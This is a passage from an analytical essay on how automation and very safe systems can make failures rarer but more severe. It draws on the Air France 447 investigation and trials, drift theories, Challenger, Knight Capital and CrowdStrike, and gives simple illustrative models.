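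These crews survived mainly because they held the nose roughly where it was or descended a little. Apart from deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. Many also thought the stall warnings were inconsistent with the situation, although the BEA could explain every one by the aircraft's actual angle of attack. Ignoring a brief stall warning does little harm if nobody is pulling the nose up.

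A flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003 came closer to disaster. The BEA left it out of the 13 because there was no crew report. After ice blocked at least two probes, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose reached 13 degrees up, higher than in the first seconds of flight 447's climb. But when the stall warning sounded, the TAM pilots pushed the nose down hard, and the plane's altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

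In December 2008 Airbus counted 17 temporary probe blockages on its long-range fleet since 2003, none of which had ended in a crash. This is weak evidence of safety, because even if one blockage in ten led to a crash, there would be a 17% chance of seeing no crashes in 17 blockages. The count was also incomplete. Air France pilots had filed nine safety reports of airspeed loss in the year before the accident, and the airline found six more cases when it searched its flight data afterwards. Including unreported cases that ended safely lowers the estimated risk per event, but it also means that crews faced the fault more often than anyone knew.

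The three main explanations for why flight 447 ended differently are that the pilots' skills had eroded, that their displays misled them, and that the companies and regulators had failed to act on earlier incidents.

### Had the pilots lost their skills?

The copilot's large, repeated corrections resemble those Bainbridge expected from an out-of-practice operator. An internal Air France study had found in 2006 that some long-haul pilots had weak flying skills. The copilot who was flying had made 16 landings in the previous six months, and his colleague only nine.

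The copilots may never have learned to fly by hand at high altitude, rather than having lost the skill. The BEA's records show no lesson in it for either of them. At high altitude, each extra degree of angle of attack corresponds to a loss of about 25 knots, compared with 5 near the ground. Alternate law had also changed how the aircraft responded to sideways movements of the stick. Both copilots had practised the airspeed procedure once on an A330 simulator in the previous six months. The exercise was set just after takeoff, with no alarms and with stall protection still working. Air France pilots said that it involved little or no surprise.

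The pilots' stall training had also been at low altitude. It taught them to apply full thrust while reducing the angle of attack, and to lose as little height as possible. The copilot applied full thrust, but at 38,000 feet only a descent could have saved the aircraft. He may have been using a low-altitude technique at a height where it didn't work. The simulators could not have taught him much about the rest of the fall, because they did not reproduce a full stall.

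Automation contributed to this gap in training. Airbus's training manual described practice in recovering from unusual attitudes as superfluous because the aircraft had protections. That was reasonable for normal law, but the protections disappear in alternate law. Because they prevented most stalls, they removed a reason to train for the ones they could not prevent. This supports Bainbridge's general argument better than it supports the claim that these pilots had lost their skills through lack of practice.

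The captain's record complicates the argument for training. He had practised a stall at 33,000 feet on an earlier aircraft and done an exercise in high-altitude flight in 1997. He still did not identify the stall when he returned to the cockpit, but by then it was fully developed, the instruments were confusing, and his two colleagues were frightened.

Pilots can also make this mistake without modern automation. In December 1974 the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 forgot to switch on their probe heaters. Ice blocked the probes, and the displayed speed rose far above the true speed. The pilots tried to slow down, mistook the stall warning for the shaking that comes with excessive speed, and stalled at about 24,800 feet. US investigators recommended reminding pilots to use the nose angle when they can't trust the airspeed. Nearly all the 747 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study also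 followed a false speed until the stall warning went off.

### What the displays showed

A more specific explanation involves the flight director. Its steering bars disappear when the computers lack two valid airspeeds and reappear automatically when two agree. Under the procedure, pilots should switch it off, but this crew left it on.

Before the fault, the flight director was guiding the aircraft along a level path. Soon after its bars reappeared, it changed to a mode that targets a fixed rate of climb or descent. The target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute for ten seconds. Later it was 1,400 feet per minute, and the bars showed this for most of the time that the stall warning sounded. Following them meant pulling the nose up. A pilot who assumed that the flight director was still set for level flight would have had the kind of mode confusion that contributed to other crashes.

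The flight director can't explain the whole accident, because the copilot began pulling back on the stick before the bars vanished and kept the nose rising while they were gone. The BEA attributed his first reaction to startle. The false speed also made two of the three altitude readings drop by about 300 feet, which may have encouraged him to climb. The BEA found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling. Misleading bars are a plausible reason, although nobody knows whether he was following them.

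The BEA thought the pilot at the controls may also have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. During the stall he cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes. Pilots learn that excessive speed can make an aircraft shake, just as a stall does, but excessive speed does not cause this shaking on Airbus aircraft with computer-controlled flight. At a training conference in December 2008, Airbus warned airlines that crews might confuse the two kinds of shaking, but did not tell them that the high-speed kind does not occur on these aircraft.

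The cockpit's warning screen listed consequences of the unreliable airspeeds, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law, but no message identified the airspeeds as the basic problem. The other copilot read the messages out in no clear order. An alarm did warn of the stall, but the BEA cites experiments in which people under heavy workload failed to notice rare alarms, especially when the sound conflicted with what they could see.

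Earlier crews had flown with the same displays, and their flight directors had also reappeared automatically. The displays therefore made the error more likely but not inevitable. The same is true of the gaps in training, which those crews probably shared.

### What Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew

The French aviation authority had ordered airlines to replace one model of probe in 2001, after ice or water caused false speed readings. Many A330s, including the one that crashed, then had a model made by Thales. In September 2007 Airbus recommended a newer Thales probe, which it described as better in heavy rain and severe icing. Air France had not yet had the problem on its long-haul aircraft, and decided to replace its old probes only when they failed.

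Air France first lost airspeed readings at high altitude in May 2008. That autumn it asked Airbus for a solution, and Airbus replied that ice crystals were probably the cause and that the new probe was unlikely to help. Another airline, Air Caraïbes, replaced the probes on all its A330s after two incidents. Its director wrote to the French aviation authority, which asked the European regulator, EASA, whether it would make the change compulsory. In March 2009 EASA decided against it and asked Airbus for a yearly review of such incidents.

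That decision rested on Airbus's classification of the fault as "major", below the two most serious categories. Airbus justified the classification partly on the grounds that pilots were trained in the procedure. But none of the 13 crews in the BEA's study appears to have used it, and Air France's exercise covered only low altitude. When Air France asked about the procedure in September 2008, Airbus replied that its emergency steps were only for situations that endangered the flight, which did not include a loss of airspeed readings in cruise. The "major" classification also meant that individual cases didn't have to be reported to EASA. From late 2005 until it received the Air Caraïbes letter in September 2008, EASA heard of no further cases on these aircraft.

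In November 2008, Air France sent its pilots a bulletin describing six of the incidents. It noted that the crews had not felt close to a stall, even though the stall warning had sounded, but it did not repeat the procedure for such incidents. An Airbus document from 2004 had also listed an "undue stall warning" as a possible symptom of false airspeed. Pilots who read both had some reason to distrust the stall warning, although heeding it could have saved Flight 447.

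In April 2009, after tests by Thales, Airbus told Air France that the newer probe seemed to perform much better. The airline decided to replace the probes on its whole long-haul fleet, and the first batch arrived on 26 May, six days before the crash. New probes might have prevented the crash, but this is uncertain because no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions at that height. Realistic practice at high altitude, which airlines have since introduced, would have been useful however well the probes worked.

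The failure to learn from earlier incidents explains why crews were still wrongly prepared for a known fault. This crew crashed when others had not mainly because of the long pull on the stick and the unrecognized stall. These explanations are compatible. The people who assessed the risk relied on a human backup that had worked in every known earlier case, but never by the method they had assumed.

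### The trials

French judges have disagreed about whether these failures were crimes. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeal court sent Air France and Airbus to trial in 2021. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the trial court found that the companies had been imprudent, but saw no indisputable causal link between their imprudence and the accident.

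Prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), the Paris Court of Appeal, convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It fined each €225,000, the maximum. In *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the court listed four faults by Airbus:

- It did not provide a cockpit message explaining the fault.
- It had not introduced a new stall recovery procedure before the accident.
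- It underestimated how dangerous the fault was, which kept EASA from ordering corrective action.
- It was slow to inform airlines.

The court found that Air France had trained its pilots inadequately and made too little use of their reports of earlier incidents. It held that each fault had certainly, though indirectly, contributed to the deaths, and rejected the defence's argument that only the pilots were to blame. Citing experts, it said the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. The BEA, whose reports do not assign legal blame, was more doubtful about this.

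Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, which rules on points of law and does not retry the facts. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus pointed out that the conviction contradicted both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. The court had published no ruling by early December 2026, so the convictions were not yet final.

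## Why very safe systems drift towards danger

Before flight 447 crashed, every airspeed failure that ended safely made the fault look less dangerous than it was. A long run of success can also lead to drift, in which everyday practice gradually moves towards the limit of safe operation without any single step looking dangerous. Drift can happen without automation, but automation often provides the safety margin that people then use up.

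### Three boundaries

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial accidents for decades, proposed the best-known model of drift. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as taking place within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation fails economically; beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept; and beyond the third, the work is unsafe. Within these boundaries, people can choose how to do their jobs, and they keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movements of gas molecules.

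Two pressures push these variations towards the boundary of safe operation. Managers look for cheaper ways to work, which moves practice away from economic failure, and staff look for easier ways, which moves it away from overload. A safety campaign can counter these pressures, but only while it lasts.

People see the benefit of a shortcut at once, but they may not see the danger it adds, because hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence. Suppose three independent barriers each stop 99% of errors, so that one error in a million gets past all three. If two of them decay until each stops only half, one error in 400 gets through. Staff who make one error a month would still work for 33 years, on average, before an accident. The third barrier still stops almost every error that reaches it, so the risk of disaster can rise 2,500-fold without much change in what anyone sees.

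One of Rasmussen's examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in March 1987, killing 193 people. It had left port with its bow doors open. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, lorries were overloaded, and the ship sometimes carried too many passengers. Managers had moved the ship to a port that required a different docking procedure and were putting crews under time pressure. Different departments and companies made these decisions, and nobody could see their combined effect.

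Rasmussen concludes that if the immediate cause of an accident in a system that had drifted towards danger had been absent, another would probably have triggered it later. He bases this on investigations of a few disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. He does not compare the organisations involved with others that faced the same pressures and had no disaster, so his examples can't show how often drift leads to disaster.

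### The space shuttle before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each joint had a pair of rubber seals called O-rings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers and managers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, came to accept damage to these seals.

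The original design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings. When gas eroded one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers calculated that the joint could tolerate more erosion than they had found. They then treated erosion within that limit as acceptable, and further cases in 1984 seemed to confirm their judgement. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found that gas had blown past the first ring in a joint. That April, the first ring in a joint burned through and gas eroded the second. NASA responded with a formal restriction on launches, but waived it for each later flight.

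Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". In her account, managers followed NASA's procedures for accepting a risk, and each decision became a precedent for the next. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in temperatures below 53°F. NASA managers challenged their evidence, partly because a seal had also been damaged on a warm day. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the launch went ahead at 36°F. The presidential commission that investigated the accident examined all 24 earlier launches and found seal damage on four of the 21 at 61°F or above, and on all three colder ones. The discussion that night had concentrated on flights with damage, which hid this pattern.

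Challenger differs from Rasmussen's model because NASA could see the damage when it recovered the boosters after each flight, but successful flights made the damage seem less important. The shuttle was also far from ultra-safe, with one disaster in 25 flights, and automation did not cause the problem. The case is good evidence that a competent organisation can gradually accept a dangerous condition, but it doesn't show that this is especially likely in very safe systems.

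### Spending the safety gain

Drift can also follow an improvement in safety, because people may respond to better protection by going faster, taking on more work or taking less care. This is called risk compensation.

In the 1980s, Aschenbrenner and colleagues compared Munich taxis with and without anti-lock brakes, in a study that Rasmussen cites. These brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can steer while braking hard. The taxis with them had no fewer accidents over three years. Observers who rode as passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took sharper turns and kept to their lanes less accurately. The drivers seem to have offset most of the safety gain by driving less carefully.

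Seat belts, by contrast, did not lead drivers in Newfoundland to take more risks. After the province made them compulsory in 1982, the share of drivers wearing one rose from about a sixth to three quarters. Lund and Zador (1984), in *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, compared speeds, following distances, and behaviour at yellow lights and when turning across traffic with those in Nova Scotia, which had no such law.

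One theory, risk homeostasis, holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they perceive constant. Rasmussen thought people respond instead to how close they feel to losing control. His view fits both studies, because anti-lock brakes change how a car handles and a seat belt does not. Two studies are not conclusive, but they make it unlikely that people cancel out the benefit of every safety measure.

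Rasmussen also explains how a safety improvement could make the remaining accidents worse. If people use up the extra margin it provides, the outcome depends on how well they can recover after crossing the limit. A design that delays the loss of control but makes it more sudden may therefore reduce safety.

Norwegian railways provide an example. On most lines, a train brakes automatically if it approaches a red signal too fast. In *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, Elvik and Voll (2014) cite interviews in which one driver admitted using this system "now and then for automatic stopping". The railways also simplified the departure of freight trains, which no longer have a conductor to check the signal a second time. Elvik and Voll interpret this change partly as cost-cutting and partly as adaptation to the other safety barriers.

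Trains passed red signals almost 700 times a year between 2006 and 2011, usually because the signal was faulty or had changed too late. None of the thousands of cases since 2000 had led to a collision when Elvik and Voll wrote. Relying on the automatic brake had therefore done no visible harm, but this reliance makes a brake failure more dangerous. The interviews don't show how many drivers rely on the brake, or how much faster they drive as a result.

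### Amalberti's ultra-safe systems

René Amalberti, a French doctor and psychologist, studied pilots' errors and later worked on European aviation safety rules. In 2001 he used the term "ultra-safe" for systems with at most about one disastrous accident per ten million events, and argued that safety improvements level off near that point.

*Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* (Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues, 2005) compares the risk of death in different activities. The risk is more than 1 in 30 for climbers who attempt several of the highest Himalayan peaks, about 1 in 10,000 for surgery, and close to 1 in a million for healthy patients under anaesthetic. In European railways, nuclear power and civil aviation, the risk is below 1 in a million. To become this safe, an industry has to limit what its experts may attempt, reduce their autonomy and standardize their work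 until one professional can replace another.

The limit on how safe a system can become is probably not fixed, although a chart in Amalberti (2016), *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, still has the label "No system beyond this point" at its safe end. Between February 2009 and January 2025, US passenger airliners made over 100 million flights, and no crash killed more than one person. At one disaster per ten million flights, there would have been at least ten disasters.

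Amalberti's (2013) reasons for expecting diminishing returns are more useful than the exact figure. In *Navigating Safety*, he argues that rules create violations when people can't follow them and still meet their production targets. He estimates that staff in organisations under economic pressure may routinely depart from 40–50% of procedures. Managers tolerate this because the work gets done. A stricter rule then widens the gap between procedure and practice. Rules also pile up until nobody knows which of them keep the system safe.

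Amalberti divides safety into "controlled safety", which comes from rules and limits, and "managed safety", which comes from people's ability to adapt to surprises. Increasing controlled safety tends to reduce managed safety, because people who rarely leave the standard procedure get little practice at improvising. In the mid-1990s, one Airbus A310 crashed after taking off from Bucharest and another nearly crashed at Paris. Investigators pointed to pilots' lack of training in difficult manoeuvres. According to Amalberti, the authorities refused to bring back more manual training because they feared encouraging "heroes" who would ignore standard procedures. They preferred better warnings and more automatic protection.

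Suppressing errors has limits too. Amalberti reports that people make several errors an hour and catch most of them. A decline in their ability to catch errors predicts accidents better than the number of errors does, so a campaign that only reduces the number may miss the greater danger. Investigating every faint warning sign is also impractical, because he estimates that it would cost five to ten times as much as current safety work.

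All this makes a trade-off plausible, but it doesn't show that ultra-safe industries have made a bad one, since standardization also made them so safe.

### Would the next accident be worse?

Amalberti predicts that tomorrow's accident will be "rare but no doubt even more disastrous". He expects it to happen even though the right regulations exist, perhaps without any identifiable error, because years of success have weakened many parts of the system at once. This would explain why a disaster could still happen, but not why it would do more harm than earlier ones.

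Much of his evidence for greater severity is about money. He reports that in 2007 compensation for a young person disabled for life in a road accident reached €7 million, 10 to 20 times as much as a decade earlier, while road accidents had halved. The payment rose even though the injury was no worse. The sum set aside for a possible Boeing 747 accident in the United States also rose, from about $500 million in 1995 to $750 million in 2001.

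He also argues that the public tolerates accidents less as they become rarer. In French hospitals, official complaints per 1,000 beds rose by about 45% between 1999 and 2004. Amalberti and colleagues write that the public and politicians stop tolerating accidents because of their cost and consequences, not their frequency or severity. They treat cost as separate from severity. An accident that bankrupts an airline is severe for its owners, but it may kill no more people than one the airline would once have survived.

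His remaining argument does concern physical harm. Progress lets people build larger and faster systems and work in places that were once too difficult, so one failure can affect more people. A crash of a full Airbus A380 would kill more people than a crash of a smaller airliner. But the difference comes from the aircraft's size, whether or not its pilots have lost their skills. Automation contributes only to the extent that it makes such systems possible.

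Elvik and Voll used data from Norway's railways from 1962 to 2011 to explore Amalberti's ideas. The number of accidents per million train kilometres fell by more than 80%. The average number of deaths per fatal train accident seemed to rise, but the trend was far from statistically significant. Of the 81 people who died in the 23 fatal collisions and derailments, 46 died in two accidents, in 1975 and 2000, so a single crash can create or hide a trend in the average.

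In their data, 14 of 664 collisions, derailments and crashes into obstacles were fatal from 1962 to 1976 (2.1%), compared with 6 of 498 from 1987 to 2001 (1.2%). The numbers are small, and the reporting of minor accidents may have changed, but there is no sign here that a larger share of accidents became fatal as the railways became safer.

### Must complex systems have accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more pessimistic theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he developed after the accident at Three Mile Island. He thought that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that neither designers nor operators can foresee. Tight coupling means that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. When a system has both properties, several small failures will eventually combine into an accident.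 Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are very rare.

He also warned that safety devices add new interactions. Elvik and Voll describe two Norwegian accidents involving parking brakes. In 1993 a driver set off in a locomotive without releasing the brake, stopped when he noticed smoke, and got out to release it. The locomotive rolled away and hit a passenger train, killing several people. In 2010 empty freight cars rolled out of the Alnabru yard in Oslo after an operator released the track brake by mistake. The rules also required a parking brake, but no one at the yard knew this, and staff had never followed the rule in almost 40 years without a serious accident.

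Perrow argued that better management cannot solve the problem, because complexity and tight coupling require opposite approaches and no organisation can follow both. People need freedom to deal with unexpected interactions in a complex system, but they need strict central control to stop a failure from spreading quickly when its parts are tightly coupled.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents. According to Rasmussen, they found that aircraft carriers switched between a formal hierarchy, a more flexible arrangement for busy periods, and another for emergencies. In busy periods, several people checked the same work. The researchers had expected the constant turnover of sailors to make carriers less safe, but it seemed to help because the crew was always teaching and learning.

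This directly answers Perrow's claim that an organisation must choose between freedom and control. It answers his claim that accidents are inevitable less well, because the researchers chose organisations with good records. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US military's handling of nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear war, as the Berkeley researchers might expect, but Sagan found many dangerous near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

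The dispute is hard to resolve because Perrow does not say how often accidents should happen. Decades without one could mean that an organisation is well run or that it has not had its accident yet. His theory doesn't imply that severe accidents become more frequent as a system becomes more reliable.

### Measuring drift before an accident

The main objection to theories of drift is that drift is much easier to see after an accident. Investigators know which compromises ended in disaster and can trace them back through the years. But if staff in many successful organisations ignore up to half their procedures, as Amalberti believes, finding ignored procedures after a crash proves little. A useful measure of drift would have to distinguish dangerous shortcuts from harmless ones before an accident.

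Many industries count incidents for this purpose. Staff on Norway's main railway lines reported 2,722 incidents in 2002 and 15,995 in 2011. Elvik and Voll point out that the increase could mean hazards were getting out of control, staff were noticing and correcting more of them, or staff had become more willing to report. The number of accidents per reported incident fell sharply until 2007 and then levelled off, but there were too few accidents to tell which explanation was right.

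Automatic records avoid some of these problems. Amalberti describes a US study that found 393 harmful events among 795 hospital patients. A computerized search of medical records helped find 355 of them that two reporting systems had missed. Airlines similarly search flight recorder data for abnormal values after ordinary flights. Such searches can show whether crews are flying closer to a known limit than they did a year ago, without relying on anyone to report it. They can't show whether crews are moving towards a limit that no one has identified.

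Another approach, which Rasmussen suggested, is to check whether the assumptions behind a safety assessment still hold in daily work. This does not require waiting for an accident. For example, the assessment of the A330's speed probes assumed that crews would follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Investigators later found no evidence that any of 13 earlier crews had done so, and much of the information about those crews existed before flight 447 took off.

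It is harder to show that any of these measures predicts disasters. An airline with 500,000 flights a year and a risk of one disaster in ten million flights would expect one disaster every 20 years. Researchers would have to combine many years of data from dozens of airlines to find out whether airlines that move closer to the limit later have more crashes.

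## Three models of how severity can grow as frequency falls

When disasters are too rare for useful statistics, simple models can still show what would have to be true for severe failures to become more common. The three models here cover operators who lose practice, copies of a system that share a defect, and protection that works best against small failures. Their numbers are illustrative and are not fitted to accident records.

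### Model 1: fading backup

Suppose each operator faces L handovers a year and recovers safely from a share r(L) of them. Every handover that the operator mishandles becomes a severe failure. The number of severe failures per operator per year is then

S(L) = L × (1 − r(L))

Better automation reduces L. If operators get worse with less practice, r(L) falls too, and the result depends on how fast it falls.

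r could follow a gradual curve, r = L/(L + 10), or a steep one, r = L²/(L² + 100). On the steep curve, operators with plenty of practice are almost perfect but lose their skill quickly once handovers become rare.

| Handovers a year | Mishandled, gradual curve | Severe failures, gradual curve | Mishandled, steep curve | Severe failures, steep curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 9.1 | 1% | 1.0 |
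| 10 | 50% | 5.0 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 91% | 0.9 | 99% | 1.0 |

On the gradual curve, the severe share rises tenfold while the number of severe failures falls by 90%. On the steep curve, cutting handovers from 100 to 10 multiplies the number of severe failures by five, and a further cut to one only returns it to its original level.

Calculus gives the condition for automation to make matters worse. The slope of S is 1 − r − L × r′, where r′ is the slope of r. Severe failures increase as handovers decrease if the slope of S is negative, which means

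L × r′(L) > 1 − r(L)

A 1% cut in handovers increases severe failures only if it raises the share that operators mishandle by more than 1%, for instance from 10% to more than 10.1%. On the gradual curve this never happens, because L × r′ equals (1 − r) × L/(L + 10), which is always less than 1 − r. On the steep curve it happens whenever L is above 10, so severe failures peak at ten handovers a year.

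As with inattention, fading skill can do only limited harm, because operators can't mishandle more handovers than they get. The greatest danger therefore comes from moderately improving a system whose operators are currently very good.

The model also assumes that operators get all their practice from real handovers. Suppose they also have 20 drills a year and learn as much from each drill as from a handover. On the steep curve, there are then 0.7 severe failures a year with 100 handovers, 1.0 with 10 and 0.2 with 1, and the large peak disappears.

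*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* treats practice as something an organisation chooses and pays for. In its worked example, staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. The organisation keeps its staff in full practice if the checker is weak, but lets routine practice lapse to save money if it is strong.

| | Weak checker | Strong checker |
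|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors missed during interruptions, on average | 23.0% | 41.3% |
| Errors missed overall | 15.0% | 8.8% |

The managers in this example foresee the loss of skill and bear all the harm from missed errors, so complacency can't explain the result. They accept a weak backup because the strong checker prevents more harm than the weak backup allows. With the checker unavailable a fifth of the time, misses during interruptions rise from about 5 to 8 of every 100 errors, while total misses fall. The example counts every missed error equally, but total harm could rise if errors during an interruption did much more harm than others.

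*The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) assumes instead that people learn only from cases in which the AI fails. The share of work they must do themselves to keep their skill then rises as failures become rarer, which Bauer calls the reliability paradox. He puts this share at 75% for software development, assuming the AI fails 30% of the time, and 92% for radiology, assuming it fails 10% of the time. At those shares, automation would save little work. But the assumption about learning is very strong, since people can also learn from cases the AI gets right.

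*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) distinguishes an AI system's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions). Only reliability changes the number of handovers. In the paper's model, workers learn best alongside a system that mostly works but sometimes fails, so a firm may involve its workers most when reliability is intermediate. Workers' skill would then depend on the firm's decisions as well as on how quickly people forget.

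To confirm Model 1, researchers would have to measure r at several values of L. Data from highly automated workplaces would not be enough, because the two curves predict almost the same number of severe failures at ten handovers a year and at one. The curves differ most where operators still get plenty of practice. Every operator should also face the same fault, because automation tends to take over the easy problems first, which makes the remaining handovers harder and lowers r even if nobody has lost any skill.

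A good experiment would randomly assign crews different amounts of practice and then give them all the same unexpected fault in a simulator. Casner and colleagues' study of Boeing 747 pilots supplies at most one point on the curve relating practice to performance. The tests would also need many cases. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* calculates that 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could reveal a large shortage of skill in its example, but not the skill lost in a single period.

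### Model 2: shared faults

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a machine, and each copy fails on one day in 1,000. If the copies fail independently, about one fails each day. If every failure comes from a fault they all share, all 1,000 fail at once about every 2.7 years, and none fail in between.

| | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without a failure | 37% | 99.9% |
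| Typical worst day in ten years | 6 failures | 1,000 failures |

Total harm may differ even though the average number of failures is the same. Suppose repair crews can fix ten copies a day. When failures are independent, almost every failed copy is working again within a day. After a shared failure, the last copies wait 100 days and the average copy waits about 50, so the same number of failures causes about 50 times as much lost time. The manual backup at Swanwick also had too little capacity for a shared failure, and a robotaxi company faces a similar problem when its whole fleet stalls at once.

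One advantage of shared faults is that engineers can remove the defect from every copy once they find it, whereas independent failures may have many different causes.

Most systems have both individual and shared failures. Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, divides AI errors into individual and common (shared) ones and assumes that progress removes the individual ones first, partly because language models often make the same errors. Suppose that 90% of failures are individual and 10% are shared, and that an improvement prevents nine tenths of the individual failures but none of the shared ones. Total failures fall by 81%, and shared failures go from 10% to 53% of the remainder. But days on which everything fails are no more frequent than before. They would become more frequent only if something else changed, such as customers replacing several different products with copies of one.

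#### Knight Capital

Knight Capital's trading losses of August 2012 show how staff can spread a fault from one copy of a program to others. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated the losses and described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight sent customers' orders to the market through eight servers. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of them and missed the eighth. That server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, so on 1 August some customers' orders activated the old function on the eighth server. Power Peg used to stop once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and had not retested the function,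 so it now sent orders without stopping.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Baxter and Cartlidge gave a slightly lower total. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This left the old code active there too, and further orders set off the same fault.

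Knight fits Model 2 only in part. The trouble began on one server, where the program repeated itself so fast that each order led to about 19,000 trades. The human backup then spread the fault to all eight servers. Staff had some chance to prevent this, because Knight's system had sent them 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

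Knight also had a warning from a smaller failure in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices. Knight fixed that problem but, according to the SEC, did not broadly consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

#### CrowdStrike

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is a much closer match. CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for attacks and runs in the core of the Windows operating system. The company regularly updates the software with files that describe what to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files crashed the computers that received it.

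In February CrowdStrike had introduced a type of file with 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm at first, because the early files accepted any value in the last field, so the software never checked it. The new file required a particular value in that field, so the software tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

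CrowdStrike had several checks, but they all missed the same error. All 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the last field. A separate program that checked new files approved this one because it was written on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values. A stress test had used an earlier file and had not revealed the mismatch either. Several layers of defence give much less protection than their number suggests if one mistaken assumption can make them all fail.

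CrowdStrike also did not release the file in stages, which would have exposed the fault on a few machines first. It designs these files to respond quickly to new attacks, and staging makes some customers wait longer for protection, but it introduced staged releases afterwards.

Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of those running Windows, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. It still disrupted hospitals and airlines. The share of copies that fail can therefore be a poor guide to the harm, because some copies matter much more than others. Computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they did not use the file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. By 29 July, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again.

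#### What data would confirm Model 2

Knight and CrowdStrike show that a fault in several copies can be very costly, but two cases aren't enough to show that as failures become rarer, a larger share of them affect several copies. To show that, companies would need dated records of every copy's failures, including the cause and the software version.

If failures are independent, the variance of the daily count (a measure of how much it fluctuates) is about equal to its average. In the shared example, the variance is about 1,000 times the average. But that fleet has a 69% chance of having no failures in a year, so a short record could fail to reveal the difference. Defects found before they cause harm may be more informative, because engineers can check how many copies contain each one. Comparing successive versions would then show whether a growing share of the remaining defects is common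 to all copies.

### Model 3: selective protection

Failures in many systems vary enormously in size. A common way to describe this is a Pareto tail, in which the chance that an event does more than x units of harm is

P(X > x) = (x/x0)^−a

Here X is the harm an event causes, x0 is the smallest harm that counts as an event, and a is the tail index. A smaller a means a heavier tail. If a is 1.5, one event in 1,000 causes more than 100 times the minimum harm, since 100^−1.5 is 0.001. If a is 0.55, about 79 in 1,000 do.

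Now suppose better protection cuts the number of events from 1,000 to 100 a decade, while *a* falls from 1.5 to 0.55. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimated the lower value for nuclear accident costs after 1980. The higher value is illustrative.

| Events that do more than | Before, per decade | After, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum harm | 1,000 | 100 |
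| 10 times the minimum | 32 | 28 |
| 100 times the minimum | 1 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 times the minimum | 0.03 | 2.2 |

Events over 100 times the minimum severity become about eight times as common, even though the total number of events falls by 90%. Events become more common above any threshold higher than about 11 times the minimum. A safety manager who counted all events would report the fall in the total as an improvement.

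Whether total harm rises depends on how large an event can get. If no event can do more than 100 times the minimum harm, total harm falls by about 40%. If the limit is 10,000 times the minimum, total harm rises almost fivefold. With no limit, the average harm per event is infinite whenever a is 1 or less, so past losses give no stable estimate of future ones.

Preventing small failures makes severe failures a larger share of the total without making them more common. For large losses to become more common, the protection must also lead to some larger failures, for example because people build more houses behind a flood barrier.

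#### Highly optimized tolerance

In *Highly optimized tolerance* (1999), the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle offered a theory of why good design can leave a heavy tail. They argued that designers who tune a system for high performance accept occasional large failures. The system withstands the shocks its designers expected but remains fragile to others.

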